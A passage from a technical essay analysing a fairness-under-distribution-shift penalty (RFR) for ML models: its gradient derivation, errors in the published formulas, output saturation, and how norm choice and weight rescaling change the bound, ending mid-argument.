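Step 3 is meant to give the gradient of the penalty. For one group, the penalty is $P(\theta) = F(\theta+\varepsilon^*) - F(\theta)$, and $\varepsilon^*$ also depends on $\theta$. The chain rule therefore gives three terms:

$$\nabla P = g(\theta+\varepsilon^*) - g(\theta) + \left(\frac{\partial\varepsilon^*}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} g(\theta+\varepsilon^*).$$

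The last term is the awkward one. Since $\varepsilon^*$ comes from the gradient, its derivative involves the Hessian.

*Danskin's theorem* gives conditions under which the last term is zero. If $F$ is continuously differentiable and $\varepsilon^*$ is the exact, unique maximizer in the ball, then $\nabla P = g(\theta+\varepsilon^*) - g(\theta)$. Roughly, as $\theta$ changes, $\varepsilon^*$ moves along the surface of the ball, and at a maximum $F$ has no slope in the directions $\varepsilon^*$ can move. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, suggests the theorem for adversarial training, where the maximum is over changes to the inputs. He adds that the theorem holds only under certain conditions and that ReLU units make the loss not continuously differentiable.

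It also matters whether the maximizer is unique. The earlier example with two maximizers, $(0.005, 0.0999)$ and $(0.005, -0.0999)$, can be written as $F = 0.01\,\theta_1 + \theta_2^2$ at $\theta_2 = 0$. The first maximizer gives a gradient of about $(0, 0.2)$ for the penalty, so a training step lowers $\theta_2$, while the second gives about $(0, -0.2)$, so a training step raises it. Either step increases the penalty, however small the step is, because the penalty is lowest at $\theta_2 = 0$.

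RFR uses the first-order $\varepsilon^*$, which is generally not the exact maximizer, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But for an $L_2$ ball the last term is still small. The first-order $\varepsilon^*$ always has length $\rho$ and points along $g(\theta)$, so it can only slide at right angles to $g(\theta)$. The last term would be zero if the gradient were the same at $\theta+\varepsilon^*$ as at $\theta$. To leading order it is

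$$\frac{\rho^2}{\|g\|_2}\,H\,(I-\hat g\hat g^\top)\,H\hat g, \qquad \hat g = \frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

which shrinks with the square of the radius, while $g(\theta+\varepsilon^*)-g(\theta)$ shrinks only in proportion to the radius. In the lending model with $\rho = 0.1$, the last term is about 0.00004 for each weight, and the difference between the gradients is more than 100 times as large. For an $L_\infty$ ball the last term is zero except where a slope changes sign, because $\varepsilon^* = \rho\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ doesn't otherwise change.

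Jiang and colleagues drop this term to save computation. Dropping it is reasonable when $\rho$ times the curvature is small compared with the length of the gradient, which is also when the first-order estimate is accurate.

### A penalty on the size of the gradient

For a small radius, the remaining difference is

$$g(\theta+\varepsilon^*) - g(\theta) \approx H\varepsilon^*.$$

The right-hand side is exactly the gradient of the first-order estimate $\rho\|g\|_q$. To check this, differentiate the norm with respect to one slope:

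$$\rho\,\frac{\partial\|g\|_q}{\partial g_i} = \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{q-1}}{\|g\|_q^{\,q-1}} = \varepsilon_i^* .$$

The last equality holds because $q/p = q-1$, which makes the denominator the same as in the dual-norm formula. The slopes $g$ change with the weights at the rate $H$, so the gradient of $\rho\|g\|_q$ with respect to the weights is $H\varepsilon^*$. To first order, RFR therefore penalizes the size of the gradient of each group's average prediction. The update uses curvature but needs only two ordinary gradients and a subtraction.

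In the lending model with $\rho=0.1$, the difference between the two gradients is (−0.0056, −0.0053), and $H\varepsilon^*$ is (−0.0053, −0.0053). A training step on the penalty alone therefore raises both weights slightly.

A developer could instead add $\rho\|g\|_q$ to the loss and let software differentiate it. Dauphin and colleagues found that doing this with the corresponding penalty on the loss gradient can reduce accuracy. They trained networks with ReLU units and with GELU units, a smooth version of ReLU, to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Without the penalty, both networks reached 76.8% accuracy. As the penalty's strength was raised to 0.1, the GELU network became more accurate and the ReLU network less accurate.

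A further experiment tested whether the second derivative was responsible for the difference between the ReLU and GELU networks. It left the ReLU network's outputs and first derivatives alone, but made the software use a narrow bell curve as the second derivative instead of zero. The network then did nearly as well as the GELU network. Setting the GELU network's second derivative to zero made it perform about as badly as the original ReLU network. SAM, which takes a finite step and compares gradients, worked with both kinds of unit.

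The ReLU population from the previous section, whose average prediction is $\theta^2/2$, shows why a finite step helps. Its gradient is $\theta$, so a step of $\rho$ correctly raises the gradient by $\rho$. Software that differentiates the explicit penalty computes a Hessian of zero and doesn't move the weight. Jiang and colleagues use ReLU networks, so comparing gradients at two sets of weights is the better choice for them.

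### A missing term in the published gradient

On their conference poster, Jiang and colleagues subtract $F_a(\theta)$ from each group's maximum, as they do in the paper's definition of the penalty. But the gradient that the paper gives for use in training is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFR},a} \approx g_a(\theta+\varepsilon_a^*),$$

without the term $-g_a(\theta)$. (An intermediate line evaluates both of its gradients at $\theta$ instead of $\theta+\varepsilon_a^*$. Taken literally, that line reduces to $g_a(\theta)$, with no effect of the perturbation at all, so it is probably a slip.)

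The published formula is SAM's formula with the average prediction in place of the loss. To first order, $g(\theta+\varepsilon^*)$ is the gradient of the sum of $F(\theta)$ and the penalty, so gradient descent lowers the average prediction as well as the penalty. This is useful in SAM, where a lower loss is better, but a lender has no such reason to want lower approval scores.

The extra push is much stronger than the penalty. For the lending model, the published formula gives (0.205, 0.065) instead of (−0.0056, −0.0053). The first vector is about 28 times as long as the second and points in nearly the opposite direction. A small descent step using the first vector lowers both weights and increases the penalty.

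This extra push also interacts with the source gap, which has the same weight $\lambda$ in the objective. For any two numbers,

$$|F_0 - F_1| + F_0 + F_1 = 2\max(F_0, F_1).$$

Apart from the penalty, the published update lowers the average prediction of whichever group has the higher average. It never closes the gap by raising the other group's average. Once the averages are equal, it lowers both.

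How far the published gradient lowers the scores depends on $\lambda$. Suppose 60% of applicants in each group repay, and the model has only a bias, so it gives everyone the same score. Training with cross-entropy alone gives a score of 0.60. With $\rho = 0.1$, adding the published gradient moves the score to 0.55 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.36 for $\lambda = 0.5$, and 0.23 for $\lambda = 1$. With the missing term restored, the score is 0.61 even for $\lambda = 1$. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 turns everyone down when the score is 0.36, so the parity gap is zero.

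If the experiments used the published formula, part of any fall in the parity gap could therefore come from fewer positive decisions. An implementation may not have this problem, because automatic differentiation will include the missing term if the developer writes the penalty as $F(\theta+\varepsilon^*)-F(\theta)$ and treats $\varepsilon^*$ as a constant. Comparing each group's average score before and after adding the penalty would reveal an unwanted shift in scores.

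The paper's pseudocode has another error. Its update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLF}} + \lambda\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP}}) + \lambda\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFR}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP}}$ is the source gap. The plus sign makes the update *raise* the penalty. The last term is also outside the bracket, so the learning rate doesn't apply to it. Jiang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, which would make the penalty's step 100,000 times too large relative to the others. Moving the term inside the bracket corrects both problems and matches the stated objective. This is probably what they meant, and in any case they trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradients, so the pseudocode is only a sketch of the update.

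### Lowering the penalty without becoming robust

Even with the correct gradient, a model can lower the penalty in ways that don't help under a data shift. The main one is to push its scores towards 0 and 1. If the model ends in a logistic function, the bias entry of $g$ is the average of $f(1-f)$, as before. A norm is never smaller than any single entry, so

$$\rho\,\|g\|_q \;\ge\; \rho\;\mathbb{E}_x[f(1-f)].$$

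$f(1-f)$ is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and goes to zero as the score approaches 0 or 1. The first-order estimate can therefore approach zero only if nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. In the lending model, the gradient has length 0.222 and its bias entry is 0.210, so the lender can't lower the estimate much without lowering $f(1-f)$.

In the earlier logistic example, $\sigma(wx+b)$ with $b=0$, raising $w$ from 1 to 10 made the gradient tiny while the real change more than doubled. At $w=0$, the model gives everyone a score of 0.5, so no change in the mix of applicants can affect its average. Yet its gradient has a length of 0.25, the largest of the three, so the penalty ranks the models in the reverse order of their real changes. For any positive $w$, a training step on the penalty alone raises $w$, which increases the real change.

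Solving the maximum exactly leaves another way to lower the penalty. No score can exceed 1, so the largest rise in a group's average is at most $1-F$. A model that gives nearly everyone a score close to 1 therefore has a small penalty for any radius, even if its average could fall a long way. Penalizing the largest absolute change would close this loophole. (A network can also change its gradient norm by rescaling its layers without changing any prediction, which is a problem with how the ball measures distance.)

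A cross-entropy classification loss limits saturation. For an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, the expected cross-entropy is 0.67 at a score of 0.6 and 2.76 at a score of 0.999. At ordinary values of $\lambda$ and $\rho$, the more extreme score reduces the penalty by less than this increase in the loss. But if the network has enough capacity to memorize the training outcomes, more extreme scores lower both the cross-entropy and the penalty, so neither term limits saturation.

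Jiang and colleagues say they train with cross-entropy, but the formula they give for the loss has no logarithms:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[-Yf_\theta(X) - (1-Y)(1-f_\theta(X))].$$

This loss is linear in the score. For the same applicant, it is lowest at a score of 1, so it would encourage saturation even without the penalty. The missing logarithms are probably a typographical error, but anyone implementing the method from the paper should restore them.

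### Evidence from language models

In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the next word of web text. SAM did worse than AdamW, a standard optimizer, despite its extra backward pass.

To find out why, they split the gradient of SAM's penalty into two parts. The *logit path* lowers sharpness by changing the raw outputs, for example by making the model more confident. The *functional path* lowers it by changing how the raw outputs respond to the weights. The two parts were similar in size for most of training in image classifiers, but the logit path was far larger in language models. They also tended to point in opposite directions, so following the logit path could undo progress on the functional path.

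They argue that more confidence is a spurious way to lower sharpness because it works whether the model is right or wrong. For the model with 23.9 million weights, trained on an amount of text in proportion to its size, the results were:

| Method | Loss on new text | Top eigenvalue of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 |
| Functional-SAM with rescaled perturbation | 3.63 | 6.20 |

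SAM gave the lowest top eigenvalue and the highest loss. *Functional-SAM*, their alternative, uses the perturbed weights only to compute how the raw outputs respond to the weights. It uses the original weights to compute how the loss responds to the outputs, which removes most of the logit path. The version in the table also rescales the perturbation with AdamW's statistics. It gave a lower loss than AdamW at all four sizes they compared, up to 1.2 billion weights, where the improvement was 0.02 to 0.03. These differences are small, but repeated runs of the smallest model they tested varied by only around 0.0001.

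One can split RFR's update in the same way, using the earlier formula for the Hessian of $f=\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the raw score and $J$ is its gradient:

$$H\varepsilon^* = \mathbb{E}\,[\sigma''(z)\,(J^\top\varepsilon^*)\,J] + \mathbb{E}\,[\sigma'(z)\,(\nabla^2_\theta z)\,\varepsilon^*].$$

The first term moves scores along the logistic curve, and the second changes how the raw score responds to the weights. In the lending model the second term is zero, so RFR can lower the penalty only by moving scores along the curve. For a deep network, a version of RFR that follows Functional-SAM would keep $\sigma'(z)$ at the original weights and compute $J$ at the perturbed ones. This would remove most of the push towards saturation, but it wouldn't show that the remaining part helps under a data shift.

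A simpler precaution is to track the average of $f(1-f)$ for each group during training. If this average falls along with the penalty, the bound may be shrinking because the model's outputs are saturating.

### Why SAM can reduce overconfidence

Other evidence seems to suggest the opposite. In *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that SAM makes image classifiers less overconfident. If a model is well calibrated, then, for instance, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. On CIFAR-100, a large network's average confidence was close to its accuracy when it was trained with SAM, but well above its accuracy with ordinary training.

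Their explanation starts with a single record. Let $\mathsf{p}$ be the probability that the model gives to the true label, so the cross-entropy loss is $\ell = -\log \mathsf{p}$. SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ up the gradient of $\ell$. If the loss doesn't curve downwards too strongly along the way, it rises by at least half of the first-order amount, $\rho\|\nabla\ell\|$, and the new probability satisfies

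$$\tilde{\mathsf{p}} \;\le\; e^{-\rho\|\nabla\ell\|/2}\;\mathsf{p}.$$

They show that the loss at the perturbed weights is at least the original loss minus $k$ times the entropy of $\mathsf{p}$, plus the entropy of $\tilde{\mathsf{p}}$, where $k = (1-\tilde{\mathsf{p}})/(1-\mathsf{p})$ is greater than 1. Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5, so they conclude that SAM implicitly favours less extreme predictions. The argument is suggestive, but it isn't a proof that SAM raises entropy, because reducing the perturbed loss doesn't necessarily reduce this lower bound.

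The two findings may differ because of how often the models were trained on the same data. Singh and colleagues never trained a language model on the same batch twice. The image classifiers were trained on the same pictures many times, and Tan and colleagues note that overconfidence tends to get worse as a network starts to overfit. SAM may therefore have had more overconfidence to correct in the image classifiers.

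Neither result concerns an average prediction, and the calibration benefit has no obvious counterpart in RFR. SAM's penalty depends on the true outcome, while RFR's doesn't. For a single record with outcome $y$, equal to 0 or 1, the two gradient lengths are

$$\|\nabla_\theta\ell\| = |f-y|\,\|J\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\nabla_\theta f\| = f(1-f)\,\|J\|.$$

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.99 to an applicant who defaults. The multiplier of $\|J\|$ is 0.99 for the loss but only 0.0099 for the prediction. This confident mistake has a large effect on SAM's penalty and almost none on RFR's.

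## How the choice of norm and the scale of the weights change the bound

The bound and the training penalty both depend on how the size of a change to the weights is measured. Jiang and colleagues state their method for a general $L_p$ norm, so a developer has to choose both $p$ and the radius $\rho$. The same radius can allow very different weight changes in different norms. Even in a single norm, it can allow different changes in prediction for two sets of weights that give identical predictions before they are perturbed.

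### The same radius in different norms

In a model with $n$ weights, moving every weight by $\rho$ stays inside the $L_\infty$ ball but covers an $L_2$ distance of $\rho\sqrt n$. The matching dual norms can differ by the same factor:

$$\|g\|_2 \;\le\; \|g\|_1 \;\le\; \sqrt n\,\|g\|_2 .$$

The left side is an equality when only one weight has a non-zero slope, and the right side when all the slopes have the same size. Suppose a model has a million weights, its gradient has an $L_2$ length of 0.2 (close to the lending model's 0.222), and $\rho$ is 0.05. The first-order estimates are then:

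| How the slopes are spread | $L_1$ ball | $L_2$ ball | $L_\infty$ ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight has all the slope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Slopes follow a bell curve around zero | about 0.00005 | 0.01 | about 8 |
| All slopes have the same size | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 10 |

An average of scores between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1, so an estimate of 8 or 10 is useless to a lender. An estimate of 0.00005 is also useless, because almost any real shift will exceed it.

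Dividing the $L_\infty$ radius by 1,000 would reduce the estimate in the bell-curve row to 0.008. But changing the radius can't make the two norms equivalent, because they can rank groups differently by sensitivity. Suppose one group's gradient is (0.3, −0.4) and another's is (0.55, 0). For an $L_2$ ball, the estimates are $0.5\rho$ and $0.55\rho$, so the second group looks more sensitive. For an $L_\infty$ ball, they are $0.7\rho$ and $0.55\rho$, so the first does.

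One argument for $p=\infty$ is that the $L_\infty$ ball contains every other $L_p$ ball of the same radius. Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020) use this in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* to argue for penalizing the $L_1$ norm of the gradient, since a small value limits the first-order change for every $p$. They add that penalizing the $L_2$ norm is a poor substitute in a large network, because the $L_2$ norm would have to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ to give the same guarantee. The drawback of choosing $p=\infty$ is a looser bound, shown in the right-hand column of the table.

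The number of weights depends partly on how the model is written. If a program stores a bias as the sum of four numbers, each has the same slope as the original bias. The predictions don't change, but the bias's contribution to the $L_2$ norm doubles and its contribution to the $L_1$ norm quadruples.

### One function with two bounds

The simplest example of the problem with scale is the model $f(x) = uvx$, with weights $u$ and $v$. Multiplying $u$ by 10 and dividing $v$ by 10 leaves every prediction the same but changes the gradient with respect to the weights, which is $(vx, ux)$. At $x=1$, the gradient's length is 1.41 for weights (1, 1) and 10.0 for (10, 0.1).

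| Everyone at $x=1$, $L_2$ ball | $(u,v)=(1,1)$ | $(u,v)=(10,0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.141 | 1.000 |
| Exact worst-case change, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.146 | 1.000 |
| Real change if $x$ rises to 1.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Required radius for that change | 0.069 | 0.010 |

The linear approximation doesn't cause the difference, because the exact worst case differs as much as the estimate does. Changing $p$ doesn't remove the difference either, because the $L_1$ norms of the two gradients are 2 and 10.1, and the $L_\infty$ norms are 1 and 10.

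Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the weights of ordinary ReLU networks can also be rescaled without changing the output. Multiplying a ReLU's input by any positive $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$, so one can multiply all the weights in one layer by $\alpha$ and divide those in the next by $\alpha$ without affecting the network's output. This divides the first layer's part of the gradient by $\alpha$ and multiplies the second layer's part by $\alpha$. Dinh and colleagues worked with the training loss, and used the rescaling to turn any minimum with a non-zero Hessian into an equivalent one with curvature as large as they liked. The derivation carries over to an average prediction because it also depends on the weights only through the function they compute.

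Rescaling the weights can raise the first-order estimate without limit, but cannot lower it below a fixed minimum. In the two-weight model, the squared length of the gradient at $x=1$ is $u^2+v^2$, which is at least $2|uv|$ and equals it when $|u|=|v|$. Moving from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) therefore cuts the RFR penalty by 86% without changing the model's predictions on new data.

*Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that if a continuous family of weight changes leaves a function unchanged, the function's gradient is at right angles to that family. For the function $uv$ at $(u, v) = (10, 0.1)$, for instance, the direction that preserves $uv$ is (10, −0.1) and the gradient is (0.1, 10), so their dot product is zero. The first-order worst case in an $L_2$ ball is a step along the gradient, so none of the radius goes to changes that have no effect. The other directions are still a problem,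 because the same change in the function takes a long step from one set of weights and a short step from another.

### Radii in proportion to the weights

A natural repair is to let large weights move further than small ones. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, do this for SAM by measuring each change relative to the weight it alters:

$$\left\|\left(\frac{\varepsilon_1}{|\theta_1|},\dots,\frac{\varepsilon_n}{|\theta_n|}\right)\right\|_p \le \rho .$$

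Writing $\varepsilon_i = |\theta_i|\,\eta_i$ turns this into an ordinary ball for $\eta$, in which the slope for weight $i$ is $|\theta_i|g_i$. The first-order estimate is therefore

$$\rho\,\big\|\,(|\theta_1|g_1,\dots,|\theta_n|g_n)\,\big\|_q .$$

For $uvx$ at $x=1$, both entries are 1 at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), so the two sets of weights get the same estimate, $1.41\rho$. The exact worst cases are also the same, because rescaling multiplies each weight and its permitted change by the same factor, so the two balls contain the same functions. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each $|\theta_i|$ for stability, which makes the match approximate. With their value of 0.01, the estimate is about 4% higher at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1).

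Proportional radii also fix an earlier failure in the one-feature linear model, where the real change was $0.1|w|$ but an ordinary ball of radius 0.05 gave 0.1 for every weight $w$. The proportional ball with $\rho=0.05$ gives exactly $0.1|w|$.

This is more than a coincidence of the example. Suppose that, in the new population, each feature is multiplied by some factor between $1-\rho$ and $1+\rho$, the same factor for everyone. As in the earlier example of 5% inflation in incomes, multiplying the first-layer weights by the same factors reproduces the shift, and for $p=\infty$ that weight change is always in the proportional ball. The exact worst-case change is therefore a true upper bound for any shift of this kind. (The guarantee can fail if the developer first subtracts the old average income from each record. The 5% rise then also adds a constant to every input. Only the biases can absorb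 that constant, and a bias near zero is hardly allowed to move.)

Weights near zero cause another problem. In the lending model $\theta_1$ is exactly 0, so the proportional ball keeps it fixed, even though the average score is three times as sensitive to $\theta_1$ as to $\theta_2$. For $p=2$ the estimate is $0.098\rho$, all of it from $\theta_2$. If the lender had coded $x$ as 1 for *high*-debt applicants, the same scores would need weights of 1.386 and −1.386, and the estimate would be $0.350\rho$. This arbitrary choice of coding changes the estimate by a factor of 3.6, compared with a factor of 1.14 for the ordinary $L_2$ ball. Giving the bias $\theta_1$ a fixed radius instead, as Kwon and colleagues do in most of their experiments, reduces the factor to about 1.23.

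*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) sets the radius for a whole layer at a time. If $\theta_l$ is the list of weights in layer $l$ and $\varepsilon_l$ is the change to them, the limit is

$$\|\varepsilon_l\|_2 \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\|_2 \quad\text{for every layer } l,$$

where $\gamma$ is the permitted fraction. Each layer has its own limit, so the worst cases add up, and the first-order estimate is $\gamma\sum_l \|\theta_l\|_2\|g_l\|_2$. The paper gives two reasons for a relative limit: typical weights differ in size from layer to layer, and a ReLU network stays the same when one layer is multiplied by 10 and the next divided by 10.

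Layer-relative radii remove the effect of rescaling whole layers, but Kwon and colleagues point out that layer-wise normalization doesn't remove the effect of rescaling a single hidden unit. For example, let $f(x) = u_1v_1x + u_2v_2x$, with $u_1$ and $u_2$ in one layer, $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the next, and all four equal to 1. At $x=1$ the layer-relative estimate is $4\gamma$. Changing $u_1$ to 10 and $v_1$ to 0.1 doesn't change the function, but it raises this estimate to $20.2\gamma$, while the weight-by-weight estimate stays at $2\rho$.

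### Ellipsoids

Another approach is to measure a weight change by its effect. Any positive definite matrix $M$ defines an ellipsoid of weight changes, and the same argument as for the $L_2$ ball gives the largest first-order change inside it:

$$\max_{\varepsilon^\top M\varepsilon\,\le\,\rho^2} g^\top\varepsilon \;=\; \rho\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}\,.$$

The proportional ball with $p=2$ is the case where $M$ is diagonal with entries $1/\theta_i^2$. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) describes Riemannian SAM, a general version of SAM that allows any such matrix and lets it vary with the weights.

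In *Fisher SAM*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2022) choose $M$ so that the ellipsoid contains the weight changes that have a small effect on the model's predicted probabilities. They measure that effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. For small changes, it is proportional to $\varepsilon^\top\mathcal I\varepsilon$, where $\mathcal I$ is the *Fisher information matrix*. Their example is a bell curve with a spread of $1+0.001\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is a weight. Changing $\sigma$ from 10 to 20 is a long step in ordinary distance, but it increases the spread only from 1.01 to 1.02.

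For average predictions, the Fisher ellipsoid has a surprisingly simple worst case. Take any network that ends in a logistic function with a bias, and let $J$ again be the gradient of its raw score. Then

$$g = \mathbb E[f(1-f)J], \qquad \mathcal I = \mathbb E[f(1-f)JJ^\top].$$

The bias entry of $J$ is always 1, so $g$ is just the column of $\mathcal I$ that belongs to the bias. It follows that $\mathcal I^{-1}g$ is 1 for the bias and 0 for every other weight, and the first-order estimate is

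$$\rho\sqrt{g^\top\mathcal I^{-1}g} \;=\; \rho\sqrt{\mathbb E[f(1-f)]}\,,$$

provided that both averages are over the same group. The worst change moves the bias alone, and its effect depends only on the scores. For the lender it is $0.459\rho$ under either coding of $x$.

Using the Fisher norm removes every problem with rescaling but does not fix saturation. In the earlier logistic example, the Fisher estimates for $w=0$, 1 and 10 are $0.5\rho$, $0.443\rho$ and $0.007\rho$. Like the ordinary $L_2$ estimates, they fall as the real change rises.

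For a large network the full Fisher matrix, like the Hessian, is too big to store, so Kim and colleagues keep only its diagonal. For the lender this gives $0.530\rho$, or $0.592\rho$ with the coding reversed, so the result again depends on the coding. They also replace the average of the squared gradients with the square of the batch's average gradient, which takes less computation. Each diagonal entry is then the square of the training loss's slope in that weight. Without the small constant they add to the diagonal, the first-order estimate for the training loss would therefore be $\rho\sqrt n$ whatever the gradient was. This replacement may still help training, but it can't provide a bound.

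Statisticians have long used an ellipsoid of this kind to measure the uncertainty in an estimate. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a model's estimated weights, setting $M=\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a worst case of $\rho\sqrt{g^\top\Sigma g}$. The square root is the *delta-method* standard error of the average prediction, as UCLA OARC's *How can I calculate standard errors for adjusted predictions* explains, and standard software reports it. In an example with 3,000 records, Stata's *Compute standard errors with margins* gives one treatment group an average predicted probability of 0.079 with a standard error of 0.0069. Setting $\rho=1.96$ makes the worst case 0.0136, which is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval.

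Here the radius has a clear meaning, but it measures uncertainty from having a limited sample of the source population. For a correctly specified logistic regression with $N$ records, $\Sigma$ is approximately $\mathcal I^{-1}/N$. A lender with 10,000 Louisiana applications would get a standard error of 0.0046 and a 95% half-width of 0.009, a quarter of the real change in New York County. With a million applications, the half-width would fall to 0.0009, but the real change in New York County would stay the same.

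### Matrices and attention

The $L_p$ norms treat the weights as one long list, although most belong to matrices that multiply a layer's inputs. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, limit the *spectral norm* of the change to each matrix, which is the largest factor by which the change can stretch a vector. A change $E$ with a spectral norm of at most $\rho$ moves the layer's output by at most $\rho\|x\|_2$ for any input $x$.

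Write the gradient for one layer as a matrix $G$, and let $G = USV^\top$ be its singular value decomposition, where the diagonal of $S$ lists the positive singular values (the factors by which $G$ stretches certain perpendicular directions). The dual of the spectral norm is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of these values, so

$$\max_{\|E\|_{\text{spectral}}\le\rho}\langle G,E\rangle = \rho\,\|G\|_{\text{nuclear}}, \qquad E^* = \rho\,UV^\top,$$

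where $\langle G,E\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The solution keeps the directions of $G$ and sets every positive singular value to $\rho$, much as the $L_\infty$ solution sets every non-zero slope to $\pm\rho$.

For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the nuclear norm can be up to $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$ times the $L_2$ norm of the entries, and the $L_1$ norm of the entries can be up to 1,000 times the $L_2$ norm. For a single record in a fully connected layer, the nuclear norm equals the $L_2$ norm because $G$ has only one non-zero singular value. For a group of records, the two norms differ because the average combines gradients that point in different directions.

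A spectral-norm ball around the first-layer weights $W$ also covers a set of input shifts. Adding $WA$ to $W$ has the same effect as shifting every input from $x$ to $x+Ax$. If the spectral norm of $A$ is at most $\kappa$, that of $WA$ is at most $\kappa$ times that of $W$. The exact worst case over a ball of that radius is therefore an upper bound on the change in the model's average prediction under any such shift.

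Zhong and colleagues give each matrix its own limit, so the first-order estimate adds up the layers' nuclear norms. For the remaining weights, such as biases, they use the $L_2$ norm and suggest a separate radius because the two norms have different "units". With fixed radii, rescaling the weights still changes the estimate. For $uvx$ at $x=1$, treating each weight as a 1 × 1 matrix gives an estimate of $2\rho$ at $(u, v) = (1, 1)$ and $10.1\rho$ at $(10, 0.1)$.

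Their experiments on ImageNet photographs don't show which ball is better for training. With AdamW, a vision transformer reached 79.17% accuracy using the $L_2$ ball and 78.71% using the spectral ball. With Muon, an optimizer whose steps are spectral, it reached 79.97% using the $L_2$ ball and 80.23% using the spectral ball. On a shifted test set of artistic renditions, the difference between the two Muon versions was within the variation between runs.

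Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have more ways to change their weights without changing their output. In the attention layers, the score that compares two pieces of text uses the weight matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product $W_QW_K^\top$. Replacing them with $W_QA$ and $W_K(A^{-1})^\top$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves this product unchanged. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that proportional radii handle the case where one matrix is multiplied by a number and the other is divided by it. *Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) points out that these radii don't handle a general $A$, which mixes the columns of each matrix.

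The proportional estimate corrects for rescaling but loses the ordinary $L_2$ estimate's invariance to rotation. For example, let the score be $u_1v_1+u_2v_2$. It equals 2 at $u=v=(\sqrt2,0)$ and is still 2 after both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees to $(1,1)$. The $L_2$ estimate is $2\rho$ at both points, but the proportional estimate falls from $2.83\rho$ to $2\rho$.

Da Silva and colleagues instead treat all equivalent weights as a single point and measure distance between these points. They replace straight-line weight changes with the shortest curved paths in that space and show that a first-order approximation to those paths gives back the proportional measure. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) uses the same kind of space to extend Ma and Ying's result, which links each record's weight gradient to its input gradient. A small average squared gradient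 in the new space implies a small average squared input gradient if the network fits its training data exactly and an assumed link holds between the corrected gradient and the first layer's gradient.

Even if we treat equivalent weights as one point, we still have to choose how to measure the distance between different points. For example, the model $uvx$ depends only on $m=uv$. We could limit the change in $m$ to $\rho$ or to a fraction $\rho$ of $|m|$. Under either rule, equivalent weights get the same bound, but at $m=10$ the second rule's bound is ten times the first's.

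### Radii that come from the problem

Rounding is the clearest example of a real perturbation that stays within a weight ball. To run a network on a phone, developers often round each weight to the nearest point on a grid. If the grid points are $\delta$ apart and the grid covers the range of the weights, no weight moves by more than $\delta/2$. The rounding error therefore lies in an $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\delta/2$, and to first order it changes the average prediction by at most $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\|g\|_1$.

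For the lending model and a grid spacing of 0.125, the radius is 0.0625, the first-order estimate is 0.0175, and the exact worst case is 0.0179. Actual rounding leaves $\theta_1$ at 0 and moves $\theta_2$ from 1.386 to 1.375, which lowers the average by only 0.0008. Alizadeh and colleagues tested the linear approximation on a larger scale by perturbing an image classifier's weights with noise the size of 4-bit rounding error. The first-order prediction of the change in loss correlated strongly with the actual change, though it wasn't exact.

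The numbers a floating-point format can represent are spaced further apart as they get larger, so rounding error fits the proportional $L_\infty$ ball instead. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, which limits the error to about 0.4% of each weight within the format's normal range.

Outside such cases, developers usually choose the radius by trial and error. Kwon and colleagues tried radii from 0.00005 to 2 and chose 0.5 for one set of small images and 1.0 for another, because those values gave good accuracy across several networks. In their $L_2$ version, a radius of 1.0 lets a million weights each change by 0.1%, or a single weight change by 100%. These percentages don't correspond to any known difference between the training images and new ones.

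## Bounds that are guaranteed to hold

The first-order estimate can be lower than the exact worst-case change for any norm and radius. Some methods avoid this by computing an upper bound on the change in $F$ that holds for every weight change in the ball. Others bound the change in $F$ for every data distribution in a stated set, without using the ball.

### Following a weight change through the layers

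*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) bounds how far a weight change can move the output of a ReLU network with $d$ layers and no biases. Let $W_i$ be the weight matrix of layer $i$, $U_i$ the change to it, and $\|\cdot\|$ the spectral norm for matrices and the Euclidean length for vectors. Let $h_i$ be the values that layer $i$ passes on, and $\Delta_i$ the distance that the weight changes move that layer's output.

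A layer's output moves for two reasons: the values coming in have already moved, and the layer's own weights have changed. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so

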